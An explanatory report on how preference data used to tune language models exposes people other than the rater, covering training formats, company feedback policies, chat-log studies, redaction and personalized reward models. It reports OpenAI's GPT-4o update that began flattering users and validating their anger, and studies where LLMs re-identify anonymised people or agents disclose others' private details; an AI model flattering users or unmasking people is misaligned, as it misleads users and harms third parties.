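# What One Person's Feedback Reveals About Others in Preference Learning

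## What is preference data, and whose information does it contain?

Preference learning trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Companies use it to tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person chooses between two or more answers, rates them, or marks a single answer as good or bad, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers people liked. Preference data is the record of these judgements, along with the prompts and answers. A rater is anyone who gives such feedback, whether a paid annotator, a survey respondent or a user who taps a thumb icon.

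Preference data contains information about the rater and about people who gave no feedback. Users write about their relatives and colleagues, and raters resemble other people, so patterns in raters' choices support guesses about those people too. Privacy settings and consent screens address the account holder. It is harder to say whether anything protects everyone else, and the answer depends first on what the data contains and how training uses it.

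### From one choice to a tuned model

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that the user's sister, a 38-year-old teacher, has Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder. The sister does not want their brother to know, and the user asks whether to tell him. The chatbot shows two answers side by side. Answer A is to tell the brother, who may carry the same gene. Answer B is to leave the decision to the sister, and it includes suggestions for raising the subject with her. The user picks B.

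The company now holds a record with three parts: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard format. The record has no separate field for the choice because the order of the two answers shows it. The record also doesn't show that B is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

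One common next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for how much people would like that answer. Engineers usually make one by fitting a language model with a small extra component that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers B and A have rewards r_B and r_A, the probability that a rater chooses B is the logistic function σ of the difference:

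$$P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5. The difference of 1 means the predicted probability that the user picks B is about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual choice. If the user picks B, the penalty is 0.31. Had the scores been reversed, the penalty would have been 1.31, and the correction to the model would have been larger. Both scores depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so the sister's diagnosis is part of the input each time.

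In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The second term measures how much the two models differ in the answers they produce, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The user's choice of B affects the tuned model indirectly, through the scores.

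Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same records and skips the separate reward model. It treats the language model's own change since the start of training as an implied reward: an answer has a high reward if the model in training gives it a higher probability than the starting model did. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a penalty that engineers can reduce directly:

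$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected answer. If β is 0.1 and training has made B ten times likelier and A ten times less likely, the implied probability of choosing B is 61%, and further training would push it higher. With DPO the language model trains on the recorded text itself. Should answer B repeat that the sister is a teacher with Huntington's disease, those words are part of what the model learns to favour after that prompt.

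Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. AI models also make some of the preference judgements that people used to make, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what share currently comes from each.

### Where the feedback comes from

Professional annotators produce much of the preference data for the best-known models. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and can last six weeks, and the annotators follow detailed written instructions. They may rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the rating to which answer was preferred before training. Outsiders can inspect little of this data. As of 2026, no open model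 has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

What this data reveals depends on the prompts. Jiang and colleagues observe that choices on politically or ethically charged prompts may expose an annotator's beliefs or group membership. They treat the choice as sensitive and assume that the prompt and answers are not private, since these often come from public sources or a language model. Their example is a summarisation dataset used by OpenAI, in which the prompts are public Reddit posts. The assumption is reasonable for much commissioned data, but it fails for the sister, whose diagnosis is in the prompt. Even a public Reddit post can contain information about someone other than the person who wrote it.

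Surveys are a smaller source of preference data. Researchers recruit participants, ask about their backgrounds and opinions, and have them rate model answers. Because each rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it, surveys are well suited to finding out which kinds of people like which kinds of answers.

Ordinary users supply the rest. Some see two answers and pick one, as in the invented case. Much more often they see a single answer with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The team built a dataset of one million examples, each containing a reply, the prompt before it and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Hearts made up 10% of the dataset, so about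 900,000 examples come from replies that users didn't heart. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and what the team calls "AI bonding", and the last two are likely to include talk about partners and family.

Meta's engineers combined this reward model with two others, which they had trained on paid annotators' comparisons. They drew some of the prompts for the tuning stage from real user traffic. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more hearts than the baseline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirmed that the company had added a similar reward signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company thought the thumbs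 data had probably contributed.

A user can also give feedback without knowing it. Han and colleagues list several usable signals, including whether someone continues a conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they come back the following day. Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), built models to predict whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up. The team judged these predictions too easy to exploit as direct training targets, partly because users tend to press thumbs-up while saying thanks or good night at the end of a chat, and used them to rank candidate answers instead. Because the conversation itself can serve as a rating, a company with access to whole chat logs can extract preferences from people who never pressed a rating button.

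### What a rating sends to the company

A thumbs-up is one bit of information, but at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, giving one can add the surrounding conversation to the training data. OpenAI and Google say explicitly that this applies even to users who have opted out of training.

ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default, but users can opt out, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If someone who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, however, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If the user with the sick sister had opted out and then rated a helpful reply, the diagnosis would still be available for training.

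Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve its models if the user has chosen to allow it, and in a few other cases, such as chats flagged for safety review. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses a thumbs button, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The terms contain no exception for users who have declined training, though Anthropic does not state this explicitly, as OpenAI does. Material in connected services such as Google Drive is excluded unless someone copied it into the chat. According to the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats by default, but it may train on a conversation if a user rates it with the thumbs button. Owners of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the button for their staff.

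Google's rule reaches furthest back. With the "Keep Activity" setting off, Gemini chats do not train Google's models unless the user sends feedback. Google then collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, together with uploads and any data from connected apps that those chats include, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying answers. Human reviewers examine the material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years. Turning the setting off disconnects Google Workspace, but on Android phones Gemini can still work with Messages and WhatsApp, where other people write much of the text. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about others when, for instance, a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact.

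Anthropic removes the link between the feedback and the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. These steps mainly protect the user. They also protect the sister somewhat, because "my sister" does not identify anyone once the speaker is unknown, but they help much less if the user typed her name or the name of the school where she teaches. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets, which could remove such details, but it does not say how thoroughly.

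### The rater, the sister and the stranger

The rater in the example is the user, who showed a leaning towards letting patients decide who knows about their illness by choosing B. One choice is weak evidence, especially when the two answers are nearly alike, but a few hundred would give a fair idea of someone's values. The user at least saw the button and could have looked up what it does.

The sister is a mentioned person, meaning someone other than the user whom a prompt or conversation describes. The record contains her age, job, diagnosis and wish for secrecy, which the user overrode by typing these details. The brother is also a mentioned person, and the record allows an inference about his health that nobody wrote down. A child of a parent with the Huntington's gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so the sister's diagnosis implies a risk of up to about 50% for her full siblings.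 The same applies to the user, who has disclosed information about their own health while asking about someone else's.

Suppose the company has thousands of comparable choices, and people in their sixties who write formally pick answers like B far more often than others do. A model could then predict that a new user, aged 65 and formal in style, wants the same kind of family advice, even though he has rated nothing and has no connection with the sister. He is an inferred person, someone about whom the company, or anyone else with the data, draws a conclusion from the data of people who resemble him. The prediction may be wrong about him even if it is right about most people like him. The third parties of preference data are mentioned persons and inferred persons. Deleting the user's conversation would remove the sister from the dataset but would hardly change the prediction about the new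 user, because it rests on data from thousands of other people.

### Ties, similarity and difference

The contrast between the sister and the newcomer fits a more general scheme from privacy scholarship. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) says one person's privacy can depend on what other people disclose in three ways, through social ties, similarity and difference. Barocas and Levy did not have preference data in mind, and their main case study is genetic data, but the scheme also applies well to preference data. Natalie Ram, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, explains the subtypes using two people, Alice and Bob.

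The sister's tie to the user exposes information about her. In the simplest subtype, the "passthrough", Alice gives an observer information about Bob, as the user does by typing the question. "Bycatch" is information about Bob that an observer picks up incidentally, though foreseeably, while collecting Alice's. Under Google's 24-hour window, for example, a thumbs-up on a reply about the sister can also take in that morning's chat about a colleague. An observer may also identify an unknown Bob through his connection to a known Alice. Cutting the link to the user's account reduces this risk. In a fourth subtype, an observer uses Bob's tie to Alice as the reason for putting him under surveillance as well, which has no obvious counterpart in preference data.

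Data about some people can reveal information about a newcomer who resembles them. Ram's standard example is insurance, where an insurer sets one driver's premium by the accidents of others like him. The similarity may lie in the company people keep, in a socially recognised trait such as age or gender, or in something with no social meaning, such as a fondness for bulleted lists. Preference learning relies on similarity by design, since a reward model is useful only because some people's choices predict what others will like. A developer cannot remove this dependency without making the model useless, but can limit how finely the model sorts people and which traits it predicts. Traits without social meaning have a further drawback, because people who share them do not know that they form a group and so have little reason to object together.

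Difference-based dependencies can arise even when Alice and Bob have no link and don't resemble each other. An annotator whose choices differ from everyone else's stands out only because the others' choices show what is usual. If five annotators worked on a project and four identify their records, the remaining records belong to the fifth. When most people disclose something, observers may also draw conclusions about those who don't. The Meta AI dataset has a mild version of this because it treats a missing heart as a label, though the label counts against the reply, not the user. Barocas and Levy consider difference-based dependencies especially hard for an individual to resist, because trying to hide can itself look unusual. According to Ram, the remedy in their article is to collect less data from everyone.

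## How much do chats and ratings say about people outside the conversation?

Real chat logs mention many people like the fictional sister in the example. Companies do not publish the conversations their users rate, so researchers have studied chats from people who agreed to publication, created a public link or donated their history for pay. These collections are a reasonable substitute for rated conversations, because a thumbs-up can bring a whole conversation into the training data. They may understate how much rated conversations reveal about other people, since the hearts on Meta AI were concentrated in more personal chats and none of the studies below looked at rated conversations separately.

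### Seventy per cent or eight

WildChat is a public dataset of one million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that WildChat's creators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to publish their conversations, which users granted by clicking OK on a pop-up. The people those users wrote about had no way to consent through the pop-up. Before release, the creators used Presidio, Microsoft's rule-based redaction tool, to remove what personal details they could find.

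Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined the personal details that remained in WildChat. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address so that heavy users would not dominate, and ran a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, on them. It found personal information in over 70% of the queries, mostly names of people and organisations. The team also used GPT-4 to label topics, and it marked almost 15% as touching on other sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences. WildChat's creators removed more details after the team alerted them.

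The 70% is easy to misread because the detector flags any name. Story writing was among the most common tasks, so many of the names may belong to fictional characters. The detector also mistook snippets of code for web addresses, but it missed revealing passages that contained no name or number. In examples the team published with the details altered, one user has stopped texting a girlfriend who posted a video with a boy, another mentions that their parents are divorcing, and a professor puts a student's marks into a draft recommendation letter. The girlfriend, the parents and the student are all mentioned persons, but a name detector would do little to protect the girlfriend or the parents.

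A larger study found a much smaller figure. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). Users had turned these conversations into public links, which search engines or web archives had picked up. The researchers kept only what the users typed. They used fixed rules to replace items such as email addresses with placeholders, then used an open-weight language model to check whether the text disclosed private information. Of the 100,342 conversations, 8,131 (8.1%) contained at least one privacy issue.

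Much of the gap comes from what each team included. A politician's name counts toward the 70%, while the second team told its model to ignore public figures and well-known places. The users also differed. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with material they wanted to keep off their own accounts. People who share a link to a chat, however, usually think the chat is fit for others to see. Mollaeefar and colleagues call their result a lower bound for that reason.

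Their accuracy check also suggests an undercount. Three privacy experts labelled 200 conversations, and the model caught 69 of the 100 that they judged to contain private information. It did worst on profile details such as names, jobs and family, which people use to describe someone else. It registered 40 instances of these, while the experts registered 68 on average. The check can't be used to correct the 8%, though, because the 200 conversations must have been unusual. The model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 clean ones, and at that rate across the whole collection, false flags alone would have exceeded 8%.

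The longest chats were the most revealing. The team had to split 2,036 conversations into pieces for analysis. Of these conversations, 20% contained a privacy issue, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter of the user's messages. A user who rates a response near the end of such a chat can therefore also share its most personal part.

Neither study separates the user's own details from other people's. Mollaeefar and colleagues detected 1,492 names, a total that includes both users who introduced themselves and people they mentioned. Mireshghallah and colleagues had planned a category for quoted emails and messages, which would have come closest to counting other people's words in the chats. They dropped it because they checked 20 of GPT-4's labels by hand and fewer than 70% were right. They also note that it would be hard to tell whether a name in a story belongs to a real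 person the user knows.

Other researchers have deliberately left out the people users mention. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), a study of how to protect users' queries, extracted personal disclosures from WildChat and a similar dataset, and instructed the extraction model to keep only those about the user. This was again because the chats are full of invented characters. The choice makes sense for a study of users, but it means some of the most careful work on chat privacy doesn't measure how often users mention people like the sister.

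### Counting the people users ask about

Health conversations provide the best counts of people mentioned in chats, because a question about symptoms is usually about a particular patient. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, used a language model to classify over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or the management of a condition. One in seven of these, or roughly 14,000 conversations, concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. In the separate category of emotional wellbeing, 11.5% of conversations were about supporting a child, friend or relative. Microsoft AI acknowledges in *Health Check*, its summary for the public, that asking on someone's behalf calls for clearer guidance on consent and privacy.

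Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar pattern outside Microsoft's products. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories and identified 15,555 health conversations. Depending on the country, between 46% and 64% were about the user's own health. Dependents came up much more often in women's chats than in men's:

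| Country | Women's health chats about a dependent | Men's |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 11% | 1% |
| Pakistan | 9% | 4% |
| Brazil | 6% | 1% |
| India | 3% | 3% |

The sample consists of crowdworkers willing to sell their chats, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other users. They also can't be compared with Microsoft's one in seven, which covers only questions about symptoms and conditions and includes partners and other adults. Still, they show that a person's chance of appearing in this data depends on the habits of whoever looks after them. For example, a child too young to read may be in the logs because their mother asks a chatbot medical questions.

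Both studies probably undercount the people users mention, because they record whose health a conversation is mainly about. A user who asks about their own cough and adds that their father died of lung cancer would count as asking about themselves. Neither study counts how many of the people users mention could be identified by an outsider.

Estimates of how much personal information chats contain depend at least as much on the definition as on the data. Health conversations make up about 8% of the donated histories in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same donations, minus the least active users, and found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations. Their definition includes diet, exercise and sleep, and they counted after software had replaced names and places with placeholders. *Inferential Privacy Leakage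 in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used twenty categories of disclosure and flagged 35% of 1.2 million ChatGPT messages, although explicit statements of age or gender were rare.

### A preference dataset with few personal details

By contrast, a scan for personal information flagged little in one dataset built for training reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe SynPref-40M, which contains 40 million preference pairs that Skywork AI assembled from more than 40 public sources. They had a language model check every prompt and both of its answers for personal information and score each finding from 0 to 3 for sensitivity. The model flagged 28,197 samples, or about 0.07%.

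Most of those turned out to be harmless. People checked a random sample from each level and found no genuine personal information at levels 0 and 1, which left 4,739 samples at levels 2 and 3. A second model found that over 93% of these contained only indirect identifiers, such as ages, birthdates and made-up usernames. If that is right, at most about 330 of the 40 million pairs contain anything like a real name or phone number.

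The figure is so low largely because of where the data came from. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the samples. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts ask for information or help with code, and only 11% seek advice. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings from the public has a very different mix. The scan may also have missed some cases, since the team reports checking the samples the model flagged but not the millions it passed. The classification is also lenient. "My sister, a 38-year-old teacher with Huntington's disease" contains only indirect identifiers, but anyone at her school could probably work out who she is.

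In the second part of Skywork's analysis, Liu and colleagues took preference pairs with personal information at levels 2 and 3, deleted the information or replaced it with neutral placeholders, and checked whether their reward models still preferred the right answer. Accuracy ranged from 99.46% to 100%. The reward models evidently did not rely on names and birthdates to rank these answers, so a developer could remove such details before training with little loss of accuracy.

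There are two reasons for caution. One of the reward models, with eight billion parameters, averages 79% on seven public benchmarks, so a score near 100% suggests that the test pairs were easy or that the models had seen the originals in training. More importantly, the test covers details that do not affect which answer is better. The sister's diagnosis does affect this, because it also matters for her brother's health, and a rater might choose differently if the prompt said "[condition]" instead. Redaction can remove mainly names with little effect on the ratings, while the diagnosis, the most sensitive fact in the record, is part of what the rater was judging.

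The result also says nothing about whether a model trained on the original text would repeat it, which requires a different kind of test.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction tools usually look for particular strings, such as names, places and telephone numbers. Developers score a tool by the share of these strings it masks. A high score can be misleading, because a reader may still work out the masked details from the rest of the text.

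Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, measured this for every person in a document. Their test set contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts, with 1,712 people between them. Annotators, with help from a language model, listed what a reader could infer about each person in fifteen categories, including name, age, occupation and family relationship. The team then redacted the texts with several methods and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer the same details again. Their main measure is

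$$\text{protection rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{details still inferable after redaction}}{\text{details inferable before}}$$

with both counts covering all the people in the text. Suppose the user's question lets a reader infer the sister's sex, age, job and relationship to the user, plus the brother's sex and relationship. If a tool masks only "38-year-old", five of the six details remain and the protection rate is 17%. The diagnosis would not enter the calculation, since health is not one of the fifteen categories.

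In the court judgments, a conventional tool masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a model could still infer two-thirds of the details, a protection rate of only 33%. Telling GPT-4.1 to find and remove personal information raised the rate to 67%. On the short posts, the best method reached 87%. It repeatedly has a model guess facts about a person, then removes the clues that revealed those facts.

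That last method was designed to protect a single person, here the applicant in a court case or the author of a post. When Claude Sonnet redacted the judgments, the protection rate was 47% for applicants and 36% for everyone together. Because the second figure includes the applicants, the rate for the other people in the cases must have been below 36%. The same inequality appeared with five of the six models the team tried.

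The pattern reversed in the posts, where the rate for everyone was 6 to 9 percentage points above the author's. Posts tend to describe other people through the author's life, so hiding the author hides them too. One redaction turned "Married life with Lisa" into "Life with others". A short question about a sister more closely resembles these posts, while a long chat with pasted emails or legal papers more closely resembles the judgments. Companies have an obvious reason to design redaction around the account holder, which could leave everyone else more exposed in those long chats.

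Language models can also identify the speaker by name, which would expose the sister too. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 synthetic interviews about work from public information on real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They removed all personal names and asked language models to identify each interviewee, allowing up to ten web searches in most setups. The five best setups correctly identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training.

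An attacker can also use the models' confidence ratings to judge which identifications to trust. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that the six strongest search-enabled setups marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. The researchers then further redacted a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, masking employers, places and other named entities, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

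The interviewees were easy to identify, since all had sought publicity and linked to web pages about themselves. The success rate was much lower on real data. Among 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and released, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, but they had no answer key and could not tell how many they had missed. Scientists are more vulnerable, because a description of a project can lead to a published paper. Wen and Li cite earlier work that identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same release. A teacher with no public profile would be harder to find directly, but her sibling's career might be well documented online.

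Some results are more reassuring. In a trial with 100 queries, *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a language model recovered 1.53% of the values replaced by placeholders and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a test in which language models posed little risk to well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, with a warning that this could change. The *SurrogateShield* trial measured something narrower than Wen and Li did, because a model that cannot guess a deleted surname may still identify the person from the job, town and unusual hobby left in the text. The Swiss result shows that thorough anonymisation could defeat the models of the time, but anonymising millions of chats with the same care would take a lot of work.

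The evidence supports redacting chats to reduce casual exposure, but not treating redacted chats as anonymous, particularly when the user has a public life. Adding noise during training is an alternative that does not depend on finding the sensitive words, though it also has limits.

### Do language models notice other people?

Redacting with a language model works only if the model identifies the people in the text. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests this for "interdependent privacy", where one person's decision to share exposes someone else. The benchmark has 97 short scenarios about things like group photos, contact lists and meeting notes, each with a vague instruction to share something and nine questions for the model to answer about the scenario. Hussain and colleagues asked eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families every question in five wordings,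 and used two language models to grade the answers.

In over 90% of cases, six of the eight models recognised that the information belonged to more than one person. They were less reliable at naming the other people, with the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scoring about 80% and the rest between 54% and 74%. A model that cannot list the people a photo concerns would be poor at redacting it, even if it detects that there are several.

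Newer models may well do better. When Oh and colleagues were choosing a model to help label their documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified 96% of the people. That task was easier, since it involved listing everyone in a text rather than working out whose privacy a planned message would affect. But all eight models in IDP-Bench are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a weak guide to current systems.

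The benchmark's last question is whether sharing the information would be appropriate, and the right answer is always no. This is a serious design flaw, because the test cannot distinguish good judgement from a habit of refusing. Qwen2.5-72B scored between 91% and 96% on this question, although it named the other people correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models can reach the right conclusion without working out all the details, but a tendency to say no would produce the same scores.

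The question about shared ownership has the opposite problem, since its answer is always yes. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 4% on it and about 65% on appropriateness, which looks a lot like a tendency to answer no. Qwen2.5-7B scored 96% to 98% on ownership and only 60% to 63% on appropriateness. Adding scenarios in which sharing is fine, such as telling a restaurant how many friends are coming to dinner, would help show whether a model understands the questions or just tends to give the same answer. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the scenarios, was tested on them and served as one of the two graders. To check for bias, the team repeated part of the work with scenarios from a Claude model. The benchmark also tests models' judgments about sharing, and a model can judge correctly but still reveal the information when carrying out a task.

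*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) avoids both of these limits in a small experiment. An AI agent in a virtual 3D world had access to profiles of two people, and one of them asked it about the other. In 80 exchanges, the question was about something the other person had never said aloud, and the agent revealed it 47.5% of the time. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%, and a stricter rule to treat each profile as confidential cut it to 8.8%.

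The researchers also asked 40 questions that were harmless to answer because the other person had already shared the information openly. The agent answered 75% of these with no privacy instruction and 61.5% with the milder one, a drop that could be due to chance. Under the strict rule it answered only 20.5%. Much of the strict rule's apparent success came from the agent largely ceasing to talk about other people, and a benchmark made up only of questions it should refuse would have ranked that rule first.

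## How can one person's choices predict another person's preferences and traits?

Even a reward model with no personal settings uses one person's choice to predict what everyone will prefer. When the user with the sick sister picks answer B, training makes the model favour similar answers for anyone with a similar question, including the 65-year-old newcomer who has rated nothing. The model predicts his preferences correctly only if he agrees with the raters.

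People often disagree about which answer is better. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% every time. Personalized reward models try to avoid this by combining other people's choices with a few from the person whose preferences they are predicting. Researchers can also measure how much other people's data reveals about a new person's preferences by comparing the model's predictions before and after adding that person's own choices.

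### A shared basis and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, split a reward model into a large part that all users share and a small part for each user. A language model first converts a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in their experiments) that represents the text. For a pair of answers, Δ is the embedding of one answer minus the embedding of the other. All users share a matrix V, the basis, whose few columns are directions along which answers can score higher or lower. Each user u has a short list of weights w_u, one per column, for how much each direction matters to them. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the user picks the first answer:

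$$P_u = \sigma(\Delta^{\top} V w_u)$$

Training fits V and the raters' weights together. When a new user arrives, engineers freeze V and fit only that user's weights, using the few choices the user has made. With eight columns, V contains 32,768 numbers, all learned from other people, and the new user's choices determine only their own eight weights.

Suppose, in another invented case, that the newcomer asks about a relative's illness and sees two answers, one that leaves the decision to the patient and one that urges him to tell the family. V has two columns, and ΔᵀV = (2, 1), so the first answer leads by 2 points in one direction and 1 in the other. Before he has chosen anything, the model uses the average weights among existing raters, (0.4, 0.2). The score difference is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, which gives a 73% probability that he will pick the first answer. After he has made a few choices,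 the engineers fit personal weights of (1.5, −0.5), which raise the difference to 2.5 and the probability to 92%.

LoRe itself could not produce either set of weights, because it requires them to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Under that rule the score difference here would always lie between 1 and 2, so LoRe would predict the first answer for every user, with a probability of 73% to 88%. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, drop the restriction, so that one user can reward what another penalises. They also split each user's weights in two:

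$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how much an individual differs from it. In the example, w̄ is (0.4, 0.2) and the newcomer's δ is (1.1, −0.7). The 73% comes from other people's choices, and the rise to 92% depends on the newcomer's own choices.

### How much a person's own choices add

Testing this requires data that records who gave each rating. The most widely used dataset is PRISM, which *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to language models, rating up to four answers to each opening prompt. They gave 68,371 ratings in total. Community Alignment is a newer dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries.

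Four studies predicted the choices of people whose data was not used to train the shared model. One of them, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), retested LoRe alongside a new method, VRF, which also estimates its uncertainty about each user. The figures below are the percentage of held-out choices each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

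| Study and method | New users | One model for all | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe (affected by a bug) | 643 PRISM participants | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, LoRe | PRISM participants | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, VRF | PRISM participants | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Barreto and colleagues, reward features | 500 simulated users | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, reward basis | 60 Community Alignment participants | 66.6% | 65.4–66.3% |

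A formatting bug in LoRe's released code undermines its published evidence for personalization, a ten-point gain from about four choices per person. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers, so a model could identify the chosen answer by punctuation. The team reports that LoRe's creators indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published accuracies. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers alike, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly level with an off-the-shelf reward model. Lee and colleagues, using a different language model, also found no benefit from LoRe on PRISM, though their own method gained 1.4 points over the shared model.

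The reward-feature model has the same structure as LoRe, without the restriction on weights. Its eight-point gain came from a test on simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined each user by whether they liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Preferences of this kind suit a model that adds up weighted features. Even so, the personalized version needed about ten choices from a user before it helped. With five it scored 58.9%, below the shared model, and with thirty it reached 76.6%. The test shows that a short record of choices can be enough to estimate accurately how a new user weights features learned from other people's data, provided the new user's taste is a combination of theirs.

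Eldagla and colleagues tested whether that condition holds for real people. They fitted V and w̄ on 140 Community Alignment participants and applied them to 60 others. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted the choices of these 60 with 63.8% accuracy, and adding the population term raised this to 66.6%. Fitting a personal δ to 5, 10, 25 or 50 of a new participant's own choices never improved on that, and with five choices it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Personal terms also did not help among participants with more than 250 recorded pairs.

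A method that cannot detect individual preferences would give the same result, so the team tested it with artificial ones. They altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which means the method can detect a strong individual signal from about 15 choices per person. It might still miss weak preferences, or ones that the embeddings do not represent in a simple way. All the tests used embeddings from a single reward model.

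The most informative result about third parties comes from a side check, in which the team divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a population term to each. The term from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the term fitted to the other half itself. Someone who withheld all their ratings would have gained almost no protection from this kind of prediction, because several hundred strangers' ratings could predict their choices nearly as well.

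How well strangers' choices predict a person's preferences depends on who the strangers are, however. A population term learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, worse than the off-the-shelf model's 63.6%. A term learned from Community Alignment itself scored 70.5% in the same test. The two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and answers, so it is unclear which of these differences made the prediction worse.

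### What returning raters preferred

PRISM-X came closer to measuring a user's experience. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 returning PRISM participants compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model, and the second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third was a personalized version that used the pooled ratings plus a short learned code for each participant, based on that person's own 2023 ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

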